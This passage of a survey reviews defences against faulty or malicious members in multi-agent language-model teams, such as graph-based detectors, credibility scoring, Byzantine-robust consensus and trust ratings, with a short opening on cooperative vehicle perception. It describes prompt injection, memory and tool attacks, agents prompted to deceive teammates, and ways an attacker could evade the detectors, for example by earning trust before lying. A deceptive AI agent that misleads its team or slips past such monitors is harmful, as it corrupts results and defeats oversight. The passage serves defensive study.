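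This weighting also protects an honest vehicle when it is the only one that can see a pedestrian. The others have no information, so $q$ stays at 0.5 and the vehicle loses no trust through its separate record. But a vehicle that invents a pedestrian in the same place also loses no trust. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't judge a disputed object that no honest vehicle has been able to see. Even if one honest vehicle has seen the object, the method may be unable to tell which of two equally trusted vehicles is lying.

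An attacker could also keep its lies short or switch them from one object to another, so that no single record contains much evidence. With late sharing, detection of invented objects rose sharply as attacks lengthened from seven to ten frames. Liu and colleagues do not guarantee detection of attacks that last only one or two frames, and they leave out attackers that falsely claim not to see an object. Such a vehicle makes no false statement about the object itself, but the receiver still doesn't learn that the object is there.

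### How close the tests came to real roads

None of these experiments used vehicles exchanging messages on a road. Tu and colleagues came closest by using real recordings, but a simulator produced the other vehicles' views. The tests of ROBOSAC, CP-Guard, MATE and SABER used only simulated scenes. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) cites a more realistic source of data, V2V4Real, a large real-world dataset for vehicle-to-vehicle perception from 2023.

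Position errors could matter a good deal outside a simulator. SABER treats two boxes as the same object if their overlap is at least 30% of the area they cover together. For a car two metres wide, a sideways error of just over a metre is enough to fail this test. An honest vehicle with a poor position estimate could then appear, frame after frame, to miss a real car and report a nonexistent one beside it, which is the pattern SABER is designed to detect.

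## Finding bad members in teams of language models

Unlike a vehicle, which can compare a partner's report with its own sensor data, a language model in a team can usually check a message only against what it already knows and what the other members write. People can read the messages, which are ordinary text, but a persuasive wrong argument can convince honest agents, which then repeat it to others. Researchers have therefore built detectors that analyze the whole conversation and try to identify members who are misleading the rest.

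### A conversation as a graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language models as a graph. Each agent is a language model with a role, a memory and sometimes tools such as web search. A link from one agent to another means that the second reads what the first writes. Each agent first answers the user's question, then reads its neighbours' answers and revises its own over several rounds. At the end, the team takes a majority vote, has one agent summarise the discussion, or uses the last agent's answer.

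Designers usually build a team of language models by writing prompts, without training the agents together to communicate. A prompt with a conflicting objective can still be enough to make a model mislead the others, as in the Werewolf games. Many teams also use the same language model in every role, so an agent can often spot a teammate's error outside its own speciality, but an argument that fools one agent may well fool them all.

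Wang and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. Prompt injection changes an agent's instructions, memory poisoning gives it false records, and a tool attack exploits the tools it uses.

### One faulty agent in six teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured how much worse the team did. One method, AutoTransform, has a language model rewrite the agent's profile so that it keeps its job but adds errors its teammates are unlikely to notice. The other, AutoInject, edits the agent's messages instead, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in each one. The other agents did not know that one of them was faulty.

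Two of the systems were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next. In two flat systems, the agents talked to each other as equals. In two hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent, such as a judge, oversaw a discussion between other agents. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems with hidden traps, translating, and judging which of two answers was better. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both released before 2025.

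| Structure | No faults | Rewritten profile | Edited messages | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because the higher-level agent sees several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because one linear and one flat system handled only code, where a faulty agent did the most harm (a drop of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation). In the three-agent linear team, the faulty agent was also the only coder, so no other agent offered an alternative.

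A more direct test used four agents, either all connected to one another or connected only to a leader. On the maths task, the score of the team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% and 28% under the two methods, and the score of the fully connected team fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. The task had only 50 questions, so the fully connected team's drop was larger by one or two questions, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

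A hierarchy also depends on its leaders. In one hierarchical system, the maths score under AutoTransform was 16 when only the agent that solved the problems was faulty. The score fell to 14 when a critic was also faulty, and to 2 when the solver and the planner were faulty.

Some errors went undetected because the agents believed a description of the work instead of checking the work itself. In all six systems, agents could accept faulty code when it had a comment claiming that the bug was fixed.

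### Asking agents to object

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger adds an instruction to each agent's profile that lets the agent question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of coding problems that the three-agent linear team solved with GPT-3.5.

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
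|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Edited messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the two remedies recovered 96% of the performance lost to a rewritten profile and 93% of that lost to edited messages, without reducing the honest team's performance. This is impressive for a few extra instructions, but code is well suited to this kind of checking because a reader can trace what a program does.

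The Challenger and the Inspector did less well against agents that argue for a wrong answer. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both on common-sense questions, with some agents instructed to mislead the others. In teams built on GPT-4o-mini, the share of agents that ended up wrong was 59.3% with no defence, 45.9% with the Challenger and 26.9% with the Inspector. In teams built on Qwen3-235B-A22B, neither helped much (79.3% with no defence, 72.8% with the Challenger and 76.3% with the Inspector). The Inspector also had to read more than twice as much text as the team itself.

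### A graph neural network that watches the team

G-Safeguard uses a GNN instead of having a language model judge each message. Here the GNN only observes the agents and does not carry their messages, as it did in the robot teams. After each round of conversation, G-Safeguard takes four steps.

First, a text-embedding model turns everything each agent has said into a vector, which becomes that agent's node feature. Second, it does the same for the messages that have passed along each link, and a small learned function merges them into one vector per edge. Third, the GNN updates each agent's vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ from its neighbours' vectors and the edges between them:

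$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(\mathbf{h}_j^{(l-1)}, \mathbf{e}_{ij}) : j \text{ sends to } i\big\}\Big).$$

Here $l$ counts the layers, $\psi$ combines a neighbour's vector with the edge vector $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$, AGGR merges the results from all neighbours, and COMB combines the merged result with the agent's own vector. A final layer turns the output into a probability that the agent is under attack. Fourth, the system cuts every outgoing link of each flagged agent. Flagged agents can still read the discussion, but their messages don't reach the other agents in the next round.

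Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations between copies of GPT-4o-mini. They knew which agents were attackers because they had placed them there. For prompt injection, they sampled 800 combinations of questions from three datasets (CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K) and team graphs of different densities. They tested the detector with five language models and four team structures: chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The table shows the percentage of agents that gave wrong or malicious output, averaged over all 20 pairings of model and structure.

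| Attack | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense (CSQA) | 26.5 | 51.3 | 29.9 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge (MMLU) | 15.6 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| Prompt injection, school maths (GSM8K) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Tools | 16.6 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Memory | 9.9 | 31.9 | 16.9 |

On the two sets of questions where misinformation spread, G-Safeguard brought the error rate back to about where it was before the agents talked. This is as expected, because cutting links stops errors from spreading but doesn't correct the ones agents make on their own. On the school maths questions, the attackers persuaded almost no other agents even without G-Safeguard.

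G-Safeguard transferred unevenly to other models. Against tool attacks, it cut the attack success rate in GPT-4o-mini teams from 26–48% to 3–4%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four team structures, averaging 26.9% compared with 20.2%. This may be because the detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations, although it transferred well to the other models in most of the question-answering tests.

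Transfer to larger teams worked better. A detector trained on teams of eight needed no retraining for teams of 20 to 80 agents. After three rounds, between 23% and 51% of agents were wrong without the detector, compared with 0% to 12% with it. The detector also identified attackers with over 80% accuracy in a separate framework where agents play different roles.

The detector works from what agents have already written, so it cannot stop the first false messages from reaching other agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some honest agents have been misled by the time it finds the attacker.

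### Agents that others have misled

Cutting off an attacker does not correct the agents it has already misled. Zhou and colleagues call a non-attacking agent infected if it began with the right answer but later gave a wrong one. In a test where attackers were active for one round, a larger share of agents was wrong after three rounds when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents. The difference was 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks.

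The INFA-Guard defence estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Its graph neural network (GNN) receives the agent's latest message vector, the vector's change since the previous round and its average over all rounds, which help it detect when an agent changes its mind. Different parts of the GNN handle early and late rounds.

INFA-Guard also uses the fact that an infected agent must have caught the error from somebody. Training adds a penalty for each agent $i$:

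$$P_{i,\text{inf}}\,\big(1 - \max_j P_{j,\text{atk}}\big)^2 \big(1 - \max_j P_{j,\text{inf}}\big)^2 ,$$

where $j$ runs over the agent's neighbours. Suppose the network gives an agent an 80% chance of being infected. If no neighbour has more than a 10% chance of being an attacker or infected, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour has a 90% chance of being an attacker, it falls to 0.006. In use, the system clears an isolated suspect if it is more than two links from any known attacker and its probability of infection is not rising. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbour as well.

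This rule can flag the wrong agent. Its proof assumes that only an attacker or an infected agent can mislead another agent, but an agent that makes an honest mistake can also persuade others. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of agents answered the common-sense questions wrong before any discussion.

INFA-Guard keeps the team's structure intact. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. A language model rewrites the answers of infected agents. The table shows the percentage of agents giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds in randomly connected teams.

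| Defence | Common sense, GPT-4o-mini | Common sense, Qwen3 | Tools, GPT-4o-mini | Tools, Qwen3 | Memory, GPT-4o-mini | Memory, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 14.3 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Inspector | 26.9 | 76.3 | 24.3 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 34.0 |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 |

INFA-Guard did better than G-Safeguard in every column, but part of its lead may have little to do with detection. INFA-Guard used GPT-4o to rewrite answers and prompted it to give the correct one, so a stronger model was answering some of the questions in a team of GPT-4o-mini agents. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, the team's performance fell most without the replacing and rewriting.

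### Checking a message before anyone reads it

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop a harmful message before it reaches the team. This matters most when the damage cannot be undone, as when an agent leaks a password through a tool.

SAIGuard represents each agent as a vector that summarises its role, memory, tools and history. When a message arrives, the system attaches the message's vector to the recipient's and runs a GNN over the team's graph, with each layer representing one round of discussion. The GNN predicts a vector for each agent and one for the whole team. This simulation, as Shi and colleagues call it, is a rough forecast of how the message would spread, because no language model reads or replies to the message.

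To decide whether the forecast looks normal, SAIGuard uses a decoder that has learned to reconstruct these vectors from harmless conversations only. It should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. The alarm threshold for the reconstruction error is

$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},$$

where $m$ is the median error on harmless conversations and MAD is the median distance from $m$. If five harmless errors are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 1.0, the MAD is 0.1 and the threshold is about 1.44. The system raises an alarm if any agent's error or the team's error exceeds its threshold. It then blocks a harmful message from outside, or asks the sender to write the message again if someone changed it in transit. It does not remove any agent.

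The decoder trains on harmless conversations, so a designer doesn't need the examples of attacks that G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard require. Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents with three attacks in each. The table shows the attack success rate as a percentage, averaged over four structures.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
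| Tools | 54.1 | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Memory | 51.2 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| Messages changed in transit | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Average task accuracy was 63.8% with no defence, 79.5% with G-Safeguard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. SAIGuard's forecast of how messages will spread seems to contribute only a little. Without it, the F1 score for detecting harmful messages in the memory test fell from 98.7% to 96.0%, so most harmful messages must have looked unusual even without the forecast.

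These results are hard to compare with those from other papers. Three research groups tested G-Safeguard on memory attacks based on the same source, with GPT-4o-mini as the agents. With G-Safeguard, the share of agents that went wrong was about 10% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, 18% in those by Zhou and colleagues, and 40% in those by Shi and colleagues. Without it, the shares were 16%, 38% and 51% respectively, so the attacks probably differed greatly in strength.

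### When most messages are honest

In the memory test, 98.4% of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.0% of all harmful messages. The first figure depends heavily on how common attacks are. If three in eight messages were harmful, as the set-up suggests, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. If a working team received only one harmful message in a thousand, the same error rates would lead SAIGuard to flag about ten honest messages for every harmful one, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

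The harm from a false alarm depends on the remedy. SAIGuard may only make an honest agent rewrite its message, but if it blocks a genuine message from outside, the content is lost. G-Safeguard silences the agent for the next round. INFA-Guard does the most damage, because replacing a specialist with a copy of another agent loses any information only the specialist had.

Designers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms. Shi and colleagues varied the multiplier of 3 in the formula and found that detection stayed stable between 2 and 4. Lower values flagged too many honest messages, and higher ones missed more attacks.

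### Attackers that know the detector

The attackers in these tests followed fixed prompts or spread planted errors, and did not learn from the detector's decisions. Zhou and colleagues took their attackers' prompts from G-Safeguard. So these tests did not include an attacker that knew how the detector worked.

A manipulative member could avoid detection by writing like an honest agent. In Werewolf games, players' public statements had overlapping embeddings whatever their objective. The member could also change its position gradually to evade INFA-Guard, which checks for changes between rounds, or answer honestly until an important question comes up.

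A knowledgeable attacker could also exploit INFA-Guard, which replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be one. If the attacker looked more honest than every other agent, INFA-Guard could copy its role, memory and tools into other parts of the team. The attacker might even provoke this by making an honest neighbour look suspicious.

### The agent that disagrees and is right

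A team gains from having several agents only if they sometimes disagree. Huang and colleagues found that even deliberate errors could help a team. In one coding task, an obvious planted error prompted a teammate to ask for corrections, and the coder then fixed an older, unnoticed bug. In debates between copies of the same model, a strange message could stop the agents from repeating the same arguments. Planted errors improved one debating team's judgement of texts by up to 12%.

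An honest agent that is the only one with the right answer behaves much like an attacker. It contradicts its neighbours, repeats its point over several rounds and tries to change their minds. If it persuades one, INFA-Guard may detect the sudden change of position and search for the neighbour that caused it. Its training labels distinguish agents that switched to a wrong answer from those that switched to the right one, but in use the detector receives only embeddings of what the agents wrote. SAIGuard has a similar weakness if the harmless conversations in its training data contain little disagreement.

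This cost probably doesn't show in the overall scores, because a guard that silences a correct minority on a few hard questions can still greatly raise average accuracy when three of eight agents are lying. A better test would give one honest agent a document that the others lack and count how often the guard cuts that agent off.

### Sending vectors between language models

Language models can also send each other internal vectors instead of text, which saves the sender from writing a message and the receiver from processing it. A small trained network, called a link, converts the sender's vectors into a form the receiver can take as input. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (September 2026) examined whether communicating this way affects how a team responds to harmful requests in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained the links on ordinary maths problems and left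 the language models unchanged.

The table shows how far each team complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged over four standard tests.

| Team | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three agents in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

The channel weakened the models' safety behaviour, though no member of the team was bad and there was no attack. In the two-agent team, the probability that an answer to a harmful request began with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with vectors. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the links for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals. When they forced the answer to start with a short refusal, compliance dropped to zero, so the receiver could evidently still refuse.

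Deliberate tampering with the links made the results much worse, raising the average score across the three teams from 27.9 with ordinary links to 76.9 under the strongest attack. The problem did not show in performance on ordinary tasks. The team with a summariser became better at both maths and science questions while complying with nearly every harmful request.

The proposed repair retrains only the links, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to ordinary questions. Across nine combinations of team and attack, it lowered the average score from 70.3 to 4.8, slightly below the 6.7 that the same teams averaged with text. Maths accuracy was about the same as with untampered links (67.4% compared with 67.2%), and accuracy on hard science questions was somewhat lower (33.6% compared with 36.4%).

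The repair is promising, but the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tests of ordinary ability covered only maths and science, so they would not show whether a repaired team had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Vector messages also make a bad member harder to find, because G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard all begin by embedding written text.

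## Weighting and voting among language-model agents

A detector must identify bad members before it can act, and a mistake can silence or replace an honest agent. A team can instead keep every member and change how much weight each one gets. To set the weights, it needs some evidence of which answers are right. Recent systems get this evidence from a central judge, from each agent's own opinion, or from an agent's experience with its partners.

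### Scores earned from past answers

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After each question, the system rates the team's final answer with a reward between −1 and 1. It then estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer and updates the scores.

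If the agents answer without talking to each other, the system can measure their contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the agents' answers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each answer changes the reward. If the agents do talk, this method would require rerunning the discussion for every possible subset of the team, so a language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the discussion and divides the credit instead. The agents never see their contribution scores, which makes the scores harder to manipulate.

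The paper gives the update as

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i\,(1 + \eta\, s_i\, r),$$

where $c_i$ is agent $i$'s credibility, $s_i$ its contribution and $\eta$ the learning rate. Under this rule, a wrong answer costs every contributor something. In the paper's two worked examples, however, an agent with exactly a fifth of the credit in a team of five keeps its score almost unchanged. The numbers fit a slightly different rule, which replaces $s_i$ with $s_i - 1/N$ for a team of $N$ and uses a learning rate of about 0.1.

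Suppose a team has two honest agents and three bad ones. The bad agents get a wrong answer accepted in the first round ($r=-1$), and the honest agents get the right answer accepted in the second ($r=+1$). With the second rule, an honest agent's first update is $0.5 \times (1 + 0.1 \times (0.05 - 0.20) \times (-1)) = 0.5075$.

| | Contribution, round 1 | Score after round 1 | Contribution, round 2 | Score after round 2 |
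|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest agent | 0.05 | 0.508 | 0.35 | 0.515 |
| Each bad agent | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 0.490 |

The printed rule gives the same scores after two rounds, to three decimals, because the two rewards cancel out.

The system can turn the answers into embeddings, average them with the scores as weights, and pick the answer closest to the average. Alternatively, it can show the answers and scores to a coordinator, another language model, which writes the final answer. If each agent's vote were weighted by its score, the three bad agents would start with 60% of the weight and still have 59% after two rounds. At this rate, the two honest agents would outweigh them after 17 questions.

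### When most of the team is bad

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested teams of five in which three agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The agents used small models (Llama 3.2, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The main comparison was with the same coordinator without the scores. With Qwen2.5 and randomly chosen links, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on school maths (GSM8K) and from 17.5% to 43% on multiple-choice maths and statistics. But a Mistral team arranged in a chain did 7 points worse on research questions with the scores.

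In another multiple-choice test, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were bad, while simpler strategies never exceeded 24%. Guessing would score about 25%, because the questions have four options. The scores made the team less sensitive to the number of bad agents, but its accuracy was only about six percentage points better than guessing.

On school maths, an ordinary majority vote did better than credibility scoring even though most of the agents were bad. The bad agents occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that honest agents had persuaded them, or that the bad agents had already misled others and wanted to hide it. Because of these switches, most answers were not always wrong when most agents were bad, so the tests were easier than the share of bad agents suggests.

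### A judge that can be wrong

Credibility scoring depends on the judge for both the reward and the contribution scores. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five.

When GPT-4o mini judged code, it often rewarded programs that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and test functions. On a sample of 50 problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%.

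In both worked examples, the team gave a wrong answer, but the judge did not lower the credibility score of the agent that had argued for that answer throughout. In one, the only agent to lose credibility had ended on the right answer. The agent that argued for the wrong answer may have been honest but mistaken, and the judge was meant to measure influence rather than accuracy. Still, a score that changes this way is a poor guide to which agent to believe next time.

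A stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be better to give the judge the question directly and do without the team.

### Each agent scores its neighbours

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use no central judge. They divide agents into three groups. Reliable agents follow the procedure and send good answers. Faulty agents also follow it but make mistakes, for example because they run a weak model. Adversarial agents ignore the procedure and may send different messages to different neighbours. Faulty and adversarial agents both count as Byzantine, but a faulty agent is honest and may recover if others correct it.

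In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent first answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1. Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It solves the problem again and scores each answer it has received.
3. Among the neighbours that score below its own answer, it drops the lowest, up to a fixed number $F$.
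4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Suppose $F=2$ and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It drops the answers scored 0.4 and 0.2 and reconsiders its own in light of the other two. If it had scored its own answer 0.3, it would have dropped only the answer scored 0.2.

The receiver computes every score, so a lying agent cannot improve its standing by claiming to be certain, as it could in CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relied on the confidence senders reported. The extra checking requires many calls to a language model. Seven agents running six rounds make 91 calls for one question.

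### What the graph condition guarantees

SAC adapts W-MSR, a rule for robots. Lee and colleagues assume that no reliable agent has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours. SAC drops only low scores, whereas W-MSR drops both high and low values, so they require an $(F+1)$-robust network instead of a $(2F+1)$-robust one. Seven agents that all hear one another form a 4-robust network, which allows $F=3$.

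The first result is that every message an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. When the receiver is reliable, its own answer is a reliable one, so any message that scores at least as high meets the condition. If the receiver keeps a message that scores lower than its own answer, it must have dropped $F$ others that scored no higher than that message. If the kept message scored below every reliable answer, the dropped ones would too, and the receiver would have $F+1$ Byzantine neighbours, which the assumption rules out.

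The reasoning doesn't apply to a faulty receiver. A receiver drops only messages that score below its own answer, so if it scores its own answer 0.3, it keeps a bad message that scores 0.4, even when every reliable answer scores 0.8.

The second result is that after every agent has dropped up to $F$ neighbours, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The team therefore can't split into groups that are completely cut off from each other. However, the proof doesn't show that this agent is honest.

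Neither result guarantees a correct answer. The scores are the receiver's own estimates, so a false answer that is convincing to it can score 0.95 and pass the filter.

### How well the filter worked

Most of the tests by Lee and colleagues used four copies of a strong model, two of a weak one and one adversarial agent. The table shows the percentage of questions the strong agents answered correctly before and after a discussion in which all seven agents were connected. The last row shows a test with four strong agents and three adversarial ones.

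| Task and strong model | CP-WBFT, before | CP-WBFT, after | SAC, before | SAC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 81 | 50 | 81 | 78 |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 85 | 17 | 83 | 82 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68 | 47 | 68 | 72 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 | 0 | 74 | 67 |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 10 | 100 | 93 |

SAC prevented the collapse that occurred with CP-WBFT, and it raised the weak agents' accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 55%. But in four of the five rows, the strong agents did slightly worse after the discussion than before it. In the last row, four of the seven agents began with the right answer to every problem, so a simple majority vote before any discussion would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right 93% of the time.

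The attack was also easy to resist. Each adversarial agent sent a stored answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. A method that relies on the claimed confidence fails badly against this, but a receiver that solves the problem itself has good reason to reject the answer. A plausible wrong answer to the right question would be a much harder test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adversarial behaviour, and that an overconfident faulty agent could reject correct answers from its neighbours and stay wrong.

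### Learning whom to ask

Both of these methods start with a fixed team. In *AEP*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) consider an open network in which agents have different owners, join and leave, and must choose whom to ask for help. Each agent keeps two ratings of every possible partner.

The first rating, trust, determines whether the agent may contact a partner at all. It combines the agent's own safety assessments with signed reports from others, and spreads these through the network much as a search engine ranks pages by the links to them. The second, quality, is a running average of how useful the partner's answers have been:

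$$q \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,q + \eta\,u, \qquad \text{rank} = \text{relevance} \times (0.7 + 0.3\,q),$$

where $u$ is the usefulness of the latest answer, from 0 to 1. A partner whose quality falls to zero still keeps 70% of its rank. Poor quality alone may therefore not stop an agent from asking a partner whose description closely matches the task.

The agents also keep a shared ledger of signed events. If an agent signs two conflicting entries for the same position in the ledger, the others blacklist it. This catches a Byzantine agent that gives different records to different partners, but not one that signs the same lie for everyone.

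### A test with 40% malicious agents

Wang and colleagues tested AEP on coding tasks in which the necessary knowledge and skills were divided among agents. They compared it with A2A, in which an agent sends requests to partners it already knows, and with broadcast, in which it contacts every partner it can reach. They also tested these two methods with Qwen3Guard, a model that screens messages for unsafe content.

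The malicious agents behaved normally until somebody asked for their help, then returned plausible but false claims or results. The damage is the normalised drop in task score:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{score without attack} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{score without attack}} .$$

A drop of 0 means the attack did no harm, and a drop of 1 means the score fell to zero. The drop is relative to each method's own clean score, so it doesn't show which method performs best overall.

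| Method | Drop, 10% malicious | Drop, 40% malicious | Contacts with malicious agents at 40%, early | The same, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 0.017 | 1.000 | 33% | 33% |
| A2A with guard | 0.357 | 0.500 | 33% | 33% |
| Broadcast | 0.000 | 0.350 | 40% | 40% |
| Broadcast with guard | 0.000 | 0.300 | 40% | 40% |
| AEP | 0.000 | 0.035 | 50% | 0% |

AEP agents at first contacted malicious partners more often than agents using the other methods did, but later stopped. The other methods cannot learn from a bad answer, so their contact rates stayed the same. The guard looks for harmful content, which a false intermediate result does not contain.

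The exact figures deserve some caution. A2A agents contacted malicious partners equally often at both levels of attack, yet the drop grew from almost nothing to a complete loss. The guard also made A2A perform much worse at the lower level. These differences suggest that the results depend heavily on which few agents were malicious, and Wang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for this test.

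The design of the attack limits the result more seriously. A malicious agent sent false material as soon as another agent asked it for help, so it never built up a good record, and its first answers could reveal that it was malicious. The attack also didn't include false ratings of honest agents, although AEP uses reports from other agents.

AEP's evidence of quality is the rating that the agent asking for help gives each answer, based on how useful it was. A program that crashes will get a poor rating, but if the requester believes a subtly false result, it may rate the liar highly and pass that rating on to others.

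### Many copies of the same mistake

Weighting and voting work best when honest agents make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single agent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer. This agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. Replacing less accurate models with more accurate ones could therefore make a team's remaining mistakes harder to outvote.

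Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority vote missed a correct answer that was available on about 14% of questions.

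Shared mistakes would affect each of the three defences:

- In credibility scoring, a judge that makes the same mistake as the team rewards the wrong answer. With the rule that fits the worked examples, a lone agent that was right and received no credit would lose 2% of its score.
- In SAC, copies of one model are likely to score their shared mistake highly and drop the correct answer. If all four strong agents are wrong, a correct agent in the fully connected team has at least five Byzantine neighbours, counting the adversary, and the guarantee allows only three.
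- In AEP, the requester may accept a partner's mistake because it would have made the same one. All the agents in the main tests ran the same model. They did hold different information, but when only one partner has a fact, the requester has little to check it against.

The SAC results on the 100 maths problems are consistent with copies of the same model making the same errors. A single strong agent initially got 81% right, and after six rounds the majority of the honest agents was right on 78%, so four copies of the model did no better than one. The weak and adversarial agents may also have lowered the team's accuracy.

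Evidence from outside the models, such as the result of running a program, can expose a mistake that every agent in the team would have made.

### Earning trust and then abusing it

An agent could answer honestly until others trust it and then lie when it matters, as malevolent Seers did in the Werewolf games.

Credibility scoring is vulnerable to an agent that earns trust and then misleads the team, because scores change slowly. Suppose an agent in a team of five has raised its score from 0.5 to 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, a wrong answer for which it gets 40% of the blame lowers its score by only 2%, so it could mislead the team 24 times before its score fell back to 0.5. It could also keep its score up indefinitely by mixing lies with good answers. If it gets 30% of the credit for each good answer and 60% of the blame for each bad one, five good answers more than make up for one lie.

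A higher learning rate would penalize lies faster, but it would also penalize honest mistakes faster and increase the effect of any errors the judge makes.

SAC has no memory from one question to the next, so an agent cannot build up trust and then abuse it. A lie on one question also does not count against the agent on the next.

In AEP, a good record reduces the effect of a lie on a partner's rank. With a learning rate of 0.2, a useless answer would lower a partner's quality from 0.9 to 0.72 and its rank by about 6%. A lie that the requester recognises as a safety incident also lowers the partner's trust, which could exclude the partner. Wang and colleagues didn't test malicious agents that first earned a good record, so the drop of 0.035 doesn't show how AEP would perform against them.

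Neither credibility scoring nor AEP's quality rating gives more weight to answers with more serious consequences. An agent could therefore build a reputation on easy, unimportant questions, then use that reputation to mislead the team on a question where a false answer does lasting damage.
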